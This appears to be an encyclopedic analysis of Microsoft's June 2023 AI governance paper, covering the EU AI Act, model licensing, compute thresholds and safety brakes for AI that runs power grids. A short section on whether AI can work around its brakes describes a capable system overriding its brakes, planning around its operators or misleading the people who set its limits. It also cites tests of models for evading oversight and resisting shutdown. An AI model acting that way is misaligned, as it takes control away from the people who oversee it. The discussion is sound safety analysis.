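# Microsoft's "Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally" (June 2023)

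## Brad Smith's June 2023 paper and the AI Act negotiations

Brad Smith's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) is a policy paper on how governments, especially the European Union, should regulate artificial intelligence. Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, heads its legal and public-policy work. He wrote the paper as a chapter of a company report, *AI in Europe: Meeting the opportunity across the EU*, and covered the same ideas in a keynote in Brussels on 29 June 2023. Most of these ideas had appeared five weeks earlier in his *Governing AI* (2023), a longer document aimed chiefly at Washington, which Microsoft released on 25 May. The June paper applies the five points of that May blueprint to Europe, where lawmakers were already negotiating a binding law, the AI Act.

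Microsoft hosted the Brussels event. The agenda in Microsoft's *Europe's Digital Transformation* (2023) gave Smith half an hour for the keynote and twenty minutes for questions, and put Brando Benifei on a panel later that morning. Benifei was one of the AI Act's rapporteurs, the members of the European Parliament who steer a bill through the chamber and negotiate its final text.

### Where the AI Act stood

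The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *European Union AI amendments approved* (2023), described it as a risk-based system of duties for the developers and deployers of AI. These duties would depend on the risk of each particular use. A few uses, such as social scoring, would be illegal. Others would be listed as high-risk, and systems for those uses would have to meet strict safeguards.

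This works for software with a fixed job, such as a program that watches students for cheating in an exam, because everyone involved knows what the program does. It is harder to apply to a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which has no fixed job. In *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, Perrigo (2023) quoted Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, who said that large language models "don't have an inherent use case" and that even the people who build them do not know everything they can do.

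Google argued that the company that puts a general-purpose model to a risky use should be responsible for it, rather than the company that trained it, because such a system is not risky until someone gives it a risky purpose. Microsoft had co-signed an industry letter in 2022 that made much the same argument. Opponents replied, as Perrigo reported, that only the developer knows how it trained the model and only the developer can change it. Rules that applied only to downstream users would then burden smaller firms and spare the largest.

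The Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved towards the opponents' position in 2022. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), drafts under the French presidency extended some obligations to general-purpose AI that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the obligations of high-risk systems.

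Parliament took a different approach on 14 June 2023, when it voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for amendments that included a new Article 28b on "foundation models". According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), the amendments defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Article 28b covered every such model, whatever its eventual use, including those released under an open-source licence.

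The duties were extensive. Under the amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) later printed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider had to do the following before release:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document the risks that remained;
- check its training data for suitability and bias;
- test the model with the help of independent experts;
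- write technical documentation that downstream companies could use;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data and build in safeguards against illegal output.

A recital in this draft stated that the duties it placed on foundation models did not turn them into high-risk systems. Article 28b made the provider responsible for ensuring that its model complied. The provider did not need an authority's permission first, as it would have under a licensing system.

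Even without licences, the draft would have placed many requirements on the industry. The day after the vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, counted 22 for foundation model providers. They scored ten providers on the 12 requirements that outsiders could check from public information, with up to four points for each. Only the open-source project Hugging Face/BigScience earned at least three quarters of the 48 points, and three providers earned less than a quarter. The researchers still thought compliance feasible, because a provider that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face/BigScience on each requirement would have scored 42. They also noted that OpenAI openly withheld details of GPT-4's data, hardware and training in its report on the model. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and sold access to GPT-4,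 so the requirements would have directly affected its business.

After Parliament's vote, the law moved to the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a law's final text. CDT Europe (2023), the Brussels arm of a digital-rights group, reported a "handshake" meeting on 14 June, the day of the vote, and further sessions on 18 July, 3 October and 26 October. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) named foundation models as an expected early focus. Smith therefore spoke after the negotiations had formally opened but nearly three weeks before the first working session, when three rival versions of the law were under negotiation.

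### The five points

In the June paper Smith kept the order of the May blueprint:

1. Governments should build on safety frameworks that already exist or are close to completion. He cites the AI Act itself, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a forthcoming international standard for managing AI.
2. The law should require "safety brakes", a means of detecting unintended behaviour and disengaging the system, in AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and city traffic.
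3. Legal duties should follow the technical architecture of AI.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems and label machine-made images and video, and academic and nonprofit researchers should get more access to computing power.
5. Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations should work together to use AI against the problems it brings, for instance in protecting democracy and teaching AI skills.

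A last part, outside the numbered points, proposes a voluntary international code.

Much of this required little of the negotiators. On the fourth point, for example, Smith wrote that Microsoft fully supported the AI Act's rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. The second and third points went beyond the draft law, and the third was most relevant to the dispute over foundation models.

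### Duties for three layers

The third point draws on the software industry's idea of a "stack", in which each layer of a product runs on the one below. In the May blueprint, Smith drew five layers and proposed regulating three of them: applications, models and data-centre infrastructure. He used GPT-4 as his example. The bottom layer was a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, which Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on machines of this kind. The top layer was the applications through which people use the model, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing Chat.

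Each layer would have its own rules. For applications, Smith thought existing law would often be enough. A bank, for example, may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, even if an AI system makes the decision. The most powerful models would need new rules on safety and security before release. Data-centre operators would also have obligations, since they control the machines those models run on.

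Microsoft worked at all three layers, so the scheme would have applied to it, but a large part of the responsibility would have gone to its customers. In June Smith wrote that those "closest to relevant decisions on design, deployment, and use" were best placed to carry the matching duties, because they understood the context. That rule is sensible for the bank, which knows its borrowers when OpenAI does not. It is weaker where the fault lies in the model's training, which the bank can neither see nor correct. Parliament had given this reason for Article 28b, citing in its recital the downstream provider's lack of control over how the model was developed.

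Unlike the industry letter of 2022, Smith accepted duties for models, but he wanted them limited to "a defined class of highly capable foundation models" and matched to each model's risk. Article 28b of Parliament's text applied to all foundation models, so it would have covered a small open-source model that Smith's proposal would very likely have left out.

Smith gave reporters a plainer version of the idea that week. In *The atom bomb or the airliner?*, a *Fortune* magazine newsletter, Jeremy Kahn recounts asking him whether foundation models could comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Smith compared the model to an engine and the application to a car. He said that a safe car needs a safe engine but also much more, and that many of the GDPR problems then under discussion probably involved "the car as much as the engine".

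The comparison explains the layers well but does not answer the question. Kahn had worried, among other things, that developers train models on vast amounts of internet text and cannot guarantee that it contains no personal data. That problem arises when developers build the engine, before there is any car. Kahn noticed the gap and told his readers they might be left scratching their heads.

### What changed between May and June

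In May, Smith wrote of the model layer: "The first will require new regulations and licensing for these models themselves." In June, he repeated the sentence without the words "and licensing". The next sentence, on obligations for infrastructure operators, is identical in both texts.

The June paper also dropped the call for a new regulator. The May blueprint had called for new law on highly capable models, "best implemented by a new government agency", and endorsed the licensing regime that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just urged on the US Congress. The third point of the June paper names no agency, although Parliament's amendments would have created an independent AI Office in Brussels, which Smith could have named. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its official summary of the vote, lists the office's tasks as advising, monitoring, coordinating and mediating.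 Licensing was not among them, and Smith did not propose adding it.

In the June paper, Microsoft still favoured licences for models, but the part about the shape of the law did not ask the EU to put them in the AI Act. Under the second point, AI that controls critical infrastructure could still run only in licensed data centres. Smith also referred readers to the May blueprint for his suggestions on each layer. Near the end, the paper lists licensing for highly capable models as one of the "key elements" of a voluntary code for the G7 group of large democracies, which the signatories would then build into their national systems. The same passage suggests that some high-risk systems could need new international agencies, modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization.

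Smith did not explain the change. He may have had a practical reason, since a trilogue reconciles texts that the three institutions have already produced, and a whole licensing regime would have been a large thing to add in the last months. A less charitable explanation, which may also be true, is that it is more comfortable to recommend a licence for a voluntary code than for a law that is about to pass.

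On public purchasing, however, Smith offered the EU more than he had offered the United States. He had proposed that companies selling critical AI systems to the US federal government should "self-attest" that they follow the NIST framework. For the EU, he suggested that public buyers of high-risk systems could require proof of compliance with international standards "via third-party audits". This was only a suggestion, but an outside audit is a much stronger check than a supplier's own word.

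### First press coverage

The first news reports did not mention the missing words. Foo (2023), in *Microsoft president goes to Europe to shape AI regulation debate*, wrote for Reuters that Smith was repeating in Brussels the message he had delivered in Washington a month earlier. That is true of the five points, but Foo does not mention the edits. The article lists safety frameworks, safety brakes and academic access, and leaves out licensing. It also adds a caution about motive, saying that such suggestions from big technology companies could help to weaken the effect of regulation on their business.

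In a Euronews interview published the same day, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*, Pitchers (2023) reported that Smith felt "encouraged" by the EU's legislation and expected a voluntary code to become mandatory in time. The headline is stronger than Smith's statement that AI needs safety brakes at several layers and that "if we do that well" people will recognise that it is not an existential risk.

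Smith's favourable view of the law stood out that week because more than 150 executives of European companies, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, had just signed an open letter against Parliament's draft. They warned that strict rules for generative AI could drive providers out of the European market.

Kahn gave the fullest account, and his is the only one of these three reports to discuss licences for models. He also put to Smith the charge of regulatory capture, that large companies were asking for rules only they could afford to meet. But after listing safety brakes, licensing and "know your customer" checks, and noting that the AI Act contained none of them, he wrongly reported Smith as saying that all three were "key to meeting both the spirit and obligations" of the law. In the published paper, that sentence is only about the customer checks, which Smith adapted from banking. He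 did not write there that companies would need licences or safety brakes to comply with the AI Act.

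## Licences for highly capable models and their data centres

A licence is official permission that a company must obtain before it begins an activity, and that the authority can later withdraw. If releasing a new AI model requires a licence, the company must wait until officials have examined the evidence and approved the release. Weaker rules let the company release the model without approval. It may only have to tell the authority about the model first (notification) or enter it in an official record (registration). If the law relies on penalties after the fact, the company pays a fine if it turns out to have broken the rules.

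In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe registration as a "check-the-box activity" and licensing as a process of review and deliberation. But they point out that some registration schemes work as licences. Under the US scheme for pesticides, for example, the environmental agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it.

### The two licences in the May blueprint

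In the May blueprint, Smith asked for two licences, one for the developers of highly capable models and one for the operators of the data centres that train or run them.

Most developers would have needed neither. For the few models at the frontier, the licence would have required a developer to:

- tell the regulator in advance about large training runs;
- assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or breakthrough abilities;
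- test the model extensively before release, using both its own staff and outside experts;
- monitor the model after release, to check that its safeguards worked and that people kept control of it.

The terms of release would have depended on the remaining risks and on how well users and regulators could manage them. A chart in the blueprint refers to licensing deployment for "permitted uses", so a regulator could presumably have allowed some uses of a model and refused others. The developer would have had to run the model in a licensed data centre.

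The second licence was mainly a way to enforce the first. A developer cannot easily hide the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a new model, even if it keeps quiet about the model itself. To get a licence, a data-centre operator would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. It would then have had to protect the models from attack and exchange intelligence about threats with developers and the regulator. Smith also suggested that operators report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Operators would also have had a part in the safety brakes for critical infrastructure. A developer could have built its own data centre and applied for a licence instead of renting from a company like Microsoft.

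Smith put several of these duties under the label KY3C, which extends the "know your customer" rule in banking. Banks must verify who their customers are, judge the risk they pose and watch their transactions for signs of crime. The AI version has three parts:

- *Know your cloud.* The developer of a powerful model uses only licensed data centres.
- *Know your customer.* For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer checks who that customer is. This could be the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator.
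- *Know your content.* A label or other mark tells the public that AI made a video or audio file.

The blueprint did not specify who would collect and keep the customer data. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September, Smith (2023) assigned the customer checks first to cloud operators. He acknowledged that lawmakers would have to balance KY3C against privacy and freedom of expression.

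### Compute and capability thresholds

A licensing law needs a test for which models it covers. The easiest measure to use is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the blueprint, Smith called compute a "tractable proxy" for what a model can do, but an imperfect one that was unlikely to last.

Suppose the law requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Company A trains a model with 8×10²⁴ operations, and company B trains one with 3×10²⁵. A's methods are four times as efficient, so B would have needed 3.2×10²⁵ operations to match A's model. The law therefore requires a licence for B's model but not for A's, which is more capable. Lowering the limit does not solve this, because any limit that covers A's model also covers B's, which used more compute.

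Guha and colleagues make the same objection and give a modest real example. A company called ThirdAI claimed to have matched GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, with 160 times the efficiency. GPT2-XL was far from the frontier by then, so the example shows that such gains are possible but not how large they are for the best models.

The alternative is to define the dangerous abilities and test for them. If A's model could plan a serious cyberattack and B's could not, only A would need a licence. Smith thought such a threshold would last longer but would be much harder to write. He proposed starting with a threshold based on compute and moving to one based on capabilities "in short order".

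He did not discuss one difficulty with that plan, which is that a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training. Regulators can therefore use a capability test to decide whether a company may release a model, but not whether it needs a licence to train one. That decision would still have to depend on compute, which the developer knows roughly before training, or on some other forecast.

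### The case for permission in advance

Smith wrote that leading American developers had set themselves high safety standards, but that society should not depend on their "good judgment and self-restraint alone". He added that other developers might underestimate the dangers or intend harm.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave a much fuller case. The 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, although the paper notes that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

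1. Future foundation models could seriously endanger the public, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon.
2. Developers cannot reliably predict such abilities, and they can miss them in testing.
3. Users find ways around a model's safeguards, and models spread quickly once someone releases or steals them.
4. Penalties after the fact may therefore come too late to prevent the worst harm.
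5. For the riskiest models, a regulator should be able to check safety before wide release, and perhaps before training.

The third step had a recent example. In February 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms, and no regulator could have recalled those copies.

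The second step gives weaker support for licensing. If developers can miss dangerous abilities when they test their own models, a regulator that relies on the same tests can miss them too. A licence would still be of some use because it would force companies to run the tests and let outsiders see the results, but it would not guarantee safety.

Anderljung and colleagues were also more cautious than Microsoft about timing. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 could impose excessive burdens, and that governments should reserve it for cases where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. In the meantime, they recommended work on safety standards and on giving regulators more information. Smith wanted governments to start with a compute threshold before anyone had settled which capabilities mattered.

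### Could a regulator judge a model?

Supporters of licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine this comparison and call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. This works only if the regulator can identify the product and its maker, measure the risks, verify that the tests took place and stop anyone who skips them.

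Medicines mostly meet these conditions. A drug is a particular molecule, and doctors have long known to look for harms such as liver damage, which trials can measure in large groups of patients. But another company can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. The worst harms from AI have no track record from which to calculate probabilities. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with regulators' failure to include a severe enough fall in house prices in their stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis.

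Guha and colleagues add two practical problems. Regulators can design a crash test for cars because they know how cars crash, but a foundation model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new licence. The FDA took a median of about ten months to review a standard drug application in 2018, and a company that changes its model every few weeks could not wait that long each time. The FDA's experience with medical devices that use AI could help, although those devices have narrow medical uses. By August 2024 the agency had approved 950 of them and was experimenting with approving limited updates in advance.

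None of this proves that licensing is impossible, and Carpenter and Ezell explicitly say they aren't claiming it is. Drug regulation developed slowly. A 1906 US law let officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. AI regulators could likewise start by requiring reports and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

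### Could anyone enforce the licence?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore the rule and that falling costs would make them ever harder to find. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. If the same happened with language models, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 2.3×10²³, far below the limit in the example above.

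They also estimated that a developer could train a model like Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, for less than $1 million. Training Falcon took 384 graphics processors 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. Many organisations could afford that, since it would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest rental price they cite ($1.44 an hour) and nearly $2.3 million at the highest ($4.10).

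But Falcon was well behind GPT-4, and Smith wanted licences only for models at the frontier. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that a rule limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible. They thought it would delay the problem by "a few years" at most, and that governments would still need extraordinary powers to enforce it. The delay could be valuable if governments used it to prepare, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Anderljung and colleagues recommend such screening alongside rules for models.

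Foreign developers are another problem for licensing. Guha and colleagues expect that they would be difficult to stop even if US allies adopted similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell, however, note that frontier training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to detect them, which supports Smith's second licence. They also suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with only a few large firms, which are easier to watch.

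### Open-source developers and regulatory capture

Many critics of licensing fear that it would leave the industry with only a few large firms. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licences would add to the power of companies that already dominate AI, and that this could make AI less safe. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. A job applicant may also be rejected by every employer that uses the same model for screening.

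Guha and colleagues conclude that licensing is especially open to regulatory capture, based on its record in other fields. One study they cite put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, a sum that keeps small firms out. Another linked lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a US state would require licences in health care.

When Kahn put this charge to Smith in June 2023, with open-source developers in mind, Smith compared the proposal to a driving licence, which the state requires of every driver and which millions of people still manage to get. He suggested that open-source developers could qualify for a model licence in the same way.

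The comparison is not convincing, because a driving test is cheap and examines a person rather than a product. More importantly, some of the conditions in the May blueprint conflict with open release. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor everyone who uses them or keep the model inside licensed data centres. An open-source developer with the money and skill to pass every safety test might still be unable to meet those conditions. Smith told Kahn that he imagined the rules could "accommodate different models", but he did not explain how. Kahn noted that Smith's other favourite comparison, civil aviation, was no more reassuring, since only a handful of companies can compete in building airliners.

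Smith also replied that governments, not companies, write the rules. That is formally correct, but in the blueprint Microsoft offered governments its "specialized knowledge" to help define the threshold, and support in setting the conditions for a licence. Regulators would have needed such help, but Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn that a regulator with too little expertise of its own is easier to capture. They propose independent expert advice, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, waiting periods before officials can join the companies they regulated, and subsidies for small developers. Microsoft also had a direct commercial interest, because it rents out data centres and "know your cloud" would have required developers to use licensed ones. That interest is a good reason for someone else to set the conditions, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

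By September 2023 Smith was giving more weight to the effect on open-source models, which he listed in his Senate testimony among the "critical consequences" that lawmakers would have to consider.

### The AI Act: duties without a licence

The EU's final AI Act sets a compute threshold but does not require a licence. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a model with systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise, and the provider must notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. This partly addresses the problem of the efficient model trained with 8×10²⁴ operations, but only if officials know about the model.

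*Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code, while Meta rebuffs guidelines* (Foo, Reuters, 2025) lists the duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models from theft and misuse. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

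Much of this resembles the conditions of Smith's licence, except that the provider does not have to wait for approval. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to restrict a model is close to the power to withdraw a licence, but the Commission can use it only after finding a reason to act.

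Thirteen independent experts also wrote a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with these duties. Smith told Reuters in July 2025 that Microsoft would probably sign the code after reading the documents, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had already signed.

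### Smith's position in the United States

Smith continued to ask for licensing by law in Washington after he had stopped asking for it in the AI Act. In his September 2023 testimony, he supported a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that proposed licensing by an independent oversight body. He repeated the main conditions from the May blueprint and again asked for licensed data centres. He added that most AI models did discrete tasks, such as translation, and needed no new legislation.

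Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis, that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency the authority to create such a licensing regime. They think the constitutional protection of free speech would probably permit licensing, but that the usual procedures for making agency rules might be too slow for AI.

Smith's May 2025 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, did not mention licences for models or data centres. Smith (2025) said the United States needed more electricity, electricians, research funding and exports, and he asked for faster federal permits for infrastructure. He also supported security standards for data centres abroad that receive advanced American chips. These standards overlap with part of the data-centre licence Microsoft had proposed earlier. The hearing was about competition with China, so the omission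 does not prove that Microsoft had changed its mind. Still, Smith had told senators in 2023 that the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation, and in 2025 he did not ask for any new safety law.

In June 2026 the US government began to restrict models without a licensing law. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, reported that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to give early access to GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by early July. A June executive order had set up a voluntary review before release and expressly avoided licensing. The government had not published its criteria for deciding which models to vet.

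Smith told Nolan that this was "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan under it. He thought the government had been right to act on the security risk but had only export controls to do it with. He said that frontier models did need assessment before release and that the government should have "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done". This is close to his 2023 reasoning, but Nolan does not report that he called for a licence.

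## Safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure

In Microsoft's May blueprint, Smith proposed that every AI system controlling infrastructure such as a power grid should have a safety brake, and that the licensed data centre running the system should provide a second one.

By Smith's definition, such a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage if it misbehaves. Engineers would build this differently for each system, but people would always have to be able to stay in control. In the June paper's shorter version, Smith describes the brakes as "fail-safe systems" for emergencies and leaves out the criteria for deciding which systems need them.

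### Which systems, and who does what

The US government counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, but much of the AI in them poses little risk. Smith gave customer service agents and office productivity tools as examples. He suggested that regulators start with AI systems that meet four criteria:

- They take decisions or actions that affect large networks.
- They process or direct physical inputs and outputs.
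- They operate autonomously or semi-autonomously.
- They pose a significant risk of large-scale harm, whether physical, economic or environmental.

Under his wording, a system would have to meet all four conditions. A program that opens and closes valves across a city's water network would qualify. A program that only recommends settings to an engineer might not, because it does not act by itself. This may be a gap, because an engineer who has accepted thousands of good recommendations may stop checking them. A program that buys and sells electricity might also not qualify, because it deals in prices and contracts, although a large enough trading error could disturb the physical supply.

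The blueprint then sets out four steps:

1. The government defines the class of systems that need brakes.
2. Developers build the brakes in from the start.
3. Operators test and monitor each system in the setting where they will use it, and the evidence must show that people can keep control.
4. The systems run only in licensed data centres.

Smith was inconsistent about who should carry out the second step, building the brakes. The detailed part of the blueprint assigns this to developers, but its foreword and the June paper assign it to operators. The difference matters when a water company buys an AI system, because the company usually cannot redesign the system. In his written testimony to the US Senate that September, Smith settled on a more workable division in which developers would build the brakes and the companies deploying the systems would have to prove that they could operate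 them. He acknowledged that relatively few AI systems yet had this kind of control over infrastructure, but he wanted rules in place before more did.

### Why Microsoft wanted two brakes

A safety brake built into the application, the software that uses AI to run the grid or the waterworks, can use details of the task. For instance, it can check the AI system's commands against current electricity demand. But a software bug or an intruder could disable the application and its brake together.

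A brake in the data centre is separate from the application, so the data-centre operator can cut the system's connections or computing power even if the application has stopped responding. Smith wanted this second layer for cases where "application-level measures fail". However, the operator may see only the traffic going in and out, and may not know whether a command to a power station makes sense. The blueprint does not explain how the operator would recognise a failure, although it calls for the operator to work closely with the infrastructure company and the regulators.

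### Human oversight and off switches

Human oversight is broader than a safety brake. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, described a strict form of oversight at the Senate hearing in September 2023, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). For any critical application, he wanted the AI system to propose an action and a person to decide whether to take it, so that a human stood between the model's output and the possible harm.

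A safety brake lets an AI system act without human approval for each action, and intervenes when something goes wrong. This is useful where decisions come too quickly for a person to review them all. An off switch does less, because someone has to notice the fault and decide to use the switch, and it does not keep the infrastructure running afterwards.

### The elevator comparison

Smith mainly compared AI to the elevator. At the 1854 World's Fair in New York, Elisha Otis rode an elevator up above a crowd and cut the cable, and his new brake caught the car at once. People came to trust elevators, and city building codes later required the brakes. Smith concluded that societies can accept a dangerous technology if they require an effective safety system.

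The elevator comparison is a fair account of how regulation can help a technology, but the engineering is different. A mechanical device can easily detect a broken cable, but a bad order from an AI system may look much like a good one. An elevator is also safe once it stops, while a power grid has to keep matching supply to demand from second to second even after its controller has stopped. Shutting down the whole grid would be safe for some equipment but cause a blackout.

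Aircraft collision-avoidance systems, another of Smith's examples, are a better comparison because they help pilots avoid a crash while the plane keeps flying. A grid must also keep running, so it needs something that can take over from the AI controller. Smith described brakes as one part of a "comprehensive approach" to system safety, which could include such a fallback, but his definition does not require one.

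### An example with numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI system controls how much electricity the power stations on a grid generate. The grid has 600 megawatts (MW) of reserve power that comes on automatically when supply falls short. A fault makes the AI system cut generation by 30 MW every second, while demand stays the same. The reserve runs out after 20 seconds, and the grid's protective equipment then starts to disconnect customers.

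The brake in the application is a separate monitor that compares the orders with demand. It takes 8 seconds to confirm that something is wrong and another 2 seconds to block the AI system and hand control to a simple conventional program. By then the grid is 300 MW short, which the reserve can cover.

Now suppose the same fault has disabled the monitor. The data-centre operator cannot see electricity demand, but it has agreed with the grid company that the AI system may not cut more than 420 MW in any minute. The system reaches that limit after 14 seconds, and the operator's equipment takes another 2 seconds to disconnect the system. By then the shortfall is 480 MW, which is still within the reserve.

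If there were only an off switch, an engineer might take 90 seconds to notice the fault, understand it and act.

| What stops the AI system | Time taken | Generation cut by then | Does the reserve cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the application | 10 seconds | 300 MW | Yes |
| Brake in the data centre | 16 seconds | 480 MW | Yes |
| Engineer with an off switch | 90 seconds | 2,700 MW | No |

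If engineers need 10 minutes to take over by hand after the AI system stops, the conventional program has to keep the grid stable for at least that long. It must start automatically when the AI system's orders stop. It must also run outside the data centre, for example in the grid company's control room, or the second brake would disconnect it along with the AI system.

The 8 seconds the monitor takes to react are also a compromise. A more sensitive monitor would react sooner but would stop a healthy system more often, and each false alarm would needlessly put the grid on its fallback. A regulator would therefore need to test the whole sequence, including the handover to people, rather than only check that a brake exists.

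### Could an AI system work around its brakes?

The blueprint raises the objection that a system more capable than people might override its brakes, or predict and plan around its operators' responses. Smith answered by citing the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group that had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities, including evading human oversight and becoming hard to shut down. The center concluded that neither model was capable enough to do those things.

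This answer was reasonable for the models of early 2023, but it did not address whether brakes would hold against a more capable model. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not support the same assurance for the most capable models. Smith also called for continued research and an industry-wide commitment to such tests, so he did not treat the results as permanent. He used the objection to introduce his case for regulating frontier models.

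The objection applies more to some designs than others. Smith wrote that "the system should possess" the ability to detect unintended behaviour and disengage, which could mean that the AI system monitors itself. A brake of that kind is only as reliable as the AI system. The 420 MW limit in the example is harder to get around, because separate equipment enforces it and the AI system cannot change it. But a capable system could still do harm within the limit, or mislead the people who set it. A grid company could reduce the danger by using a narrow program that can do little besides balance electricity supply.

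### The Senate hearing

Smith presented the idea to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023, comparing the brake to a household circuit breaker. He was less definite about the two layers than he had been in May. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that an AI system controlling critical infrastructure should have safety systems at "one, two, or all three levels", meaning models, applications and data centres.

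The senators asked him mainly about licensing, children's use of Microsoft's chatbot, elections, jobs and China, and none asked about brakes. The closest they came was when Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true". Dally then argued for keeping a person in the loop, using the power grid as one example. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog, another witness, said that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails fail to ask whether a particular AI system should exist at all. For a power grid, that would mean first asking whether an AI system needs to control it.

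The framework that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had just released used the term "safety brakes" in a different sense. In the summary from Blumenthal's office, the term appears under the protection of consumers and children. Companies would have to tell people when AI was making decisions about them, and people would have a right to human review. Those rights could help someone whose loan application a bank's software had rejected, but they would not stop a faulty grid controller. Smith nevertheless credited the framework with recognising the "critical role" of brakes, and immediately turned to the power grid.

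The press took more interest in the comparison. GeekWire opened its report with the elevator, although the interview with Smith it published afterwards covered licensing, teenagers and the prospects for legislation. Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on testing advanced models. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would bar developers from deploying such a model commercially until the model met its safety criteria.

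### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has requirements similar to safety brakes, though it does not use the term. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can notice anomalies, override its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires the system to be robust against errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

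The phrase "safe state" addresses the weakness in the elevator comparison better than Smith's definition does. The Commission had already included a stop button in its 2021 draft. The final law requires in Article 14 that people can stop the system, but it did not adopt Smith's further proposals that the system be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage by itself. If a provider supplied only a stop button, the grid would depend on the engineer who needs 90 seconds. Article 15 should lead providers to do more, but how much more will depend largely on technical standards.

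The rules for high-risk systems also do not require the data centre to be licensed or to have a second brake. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

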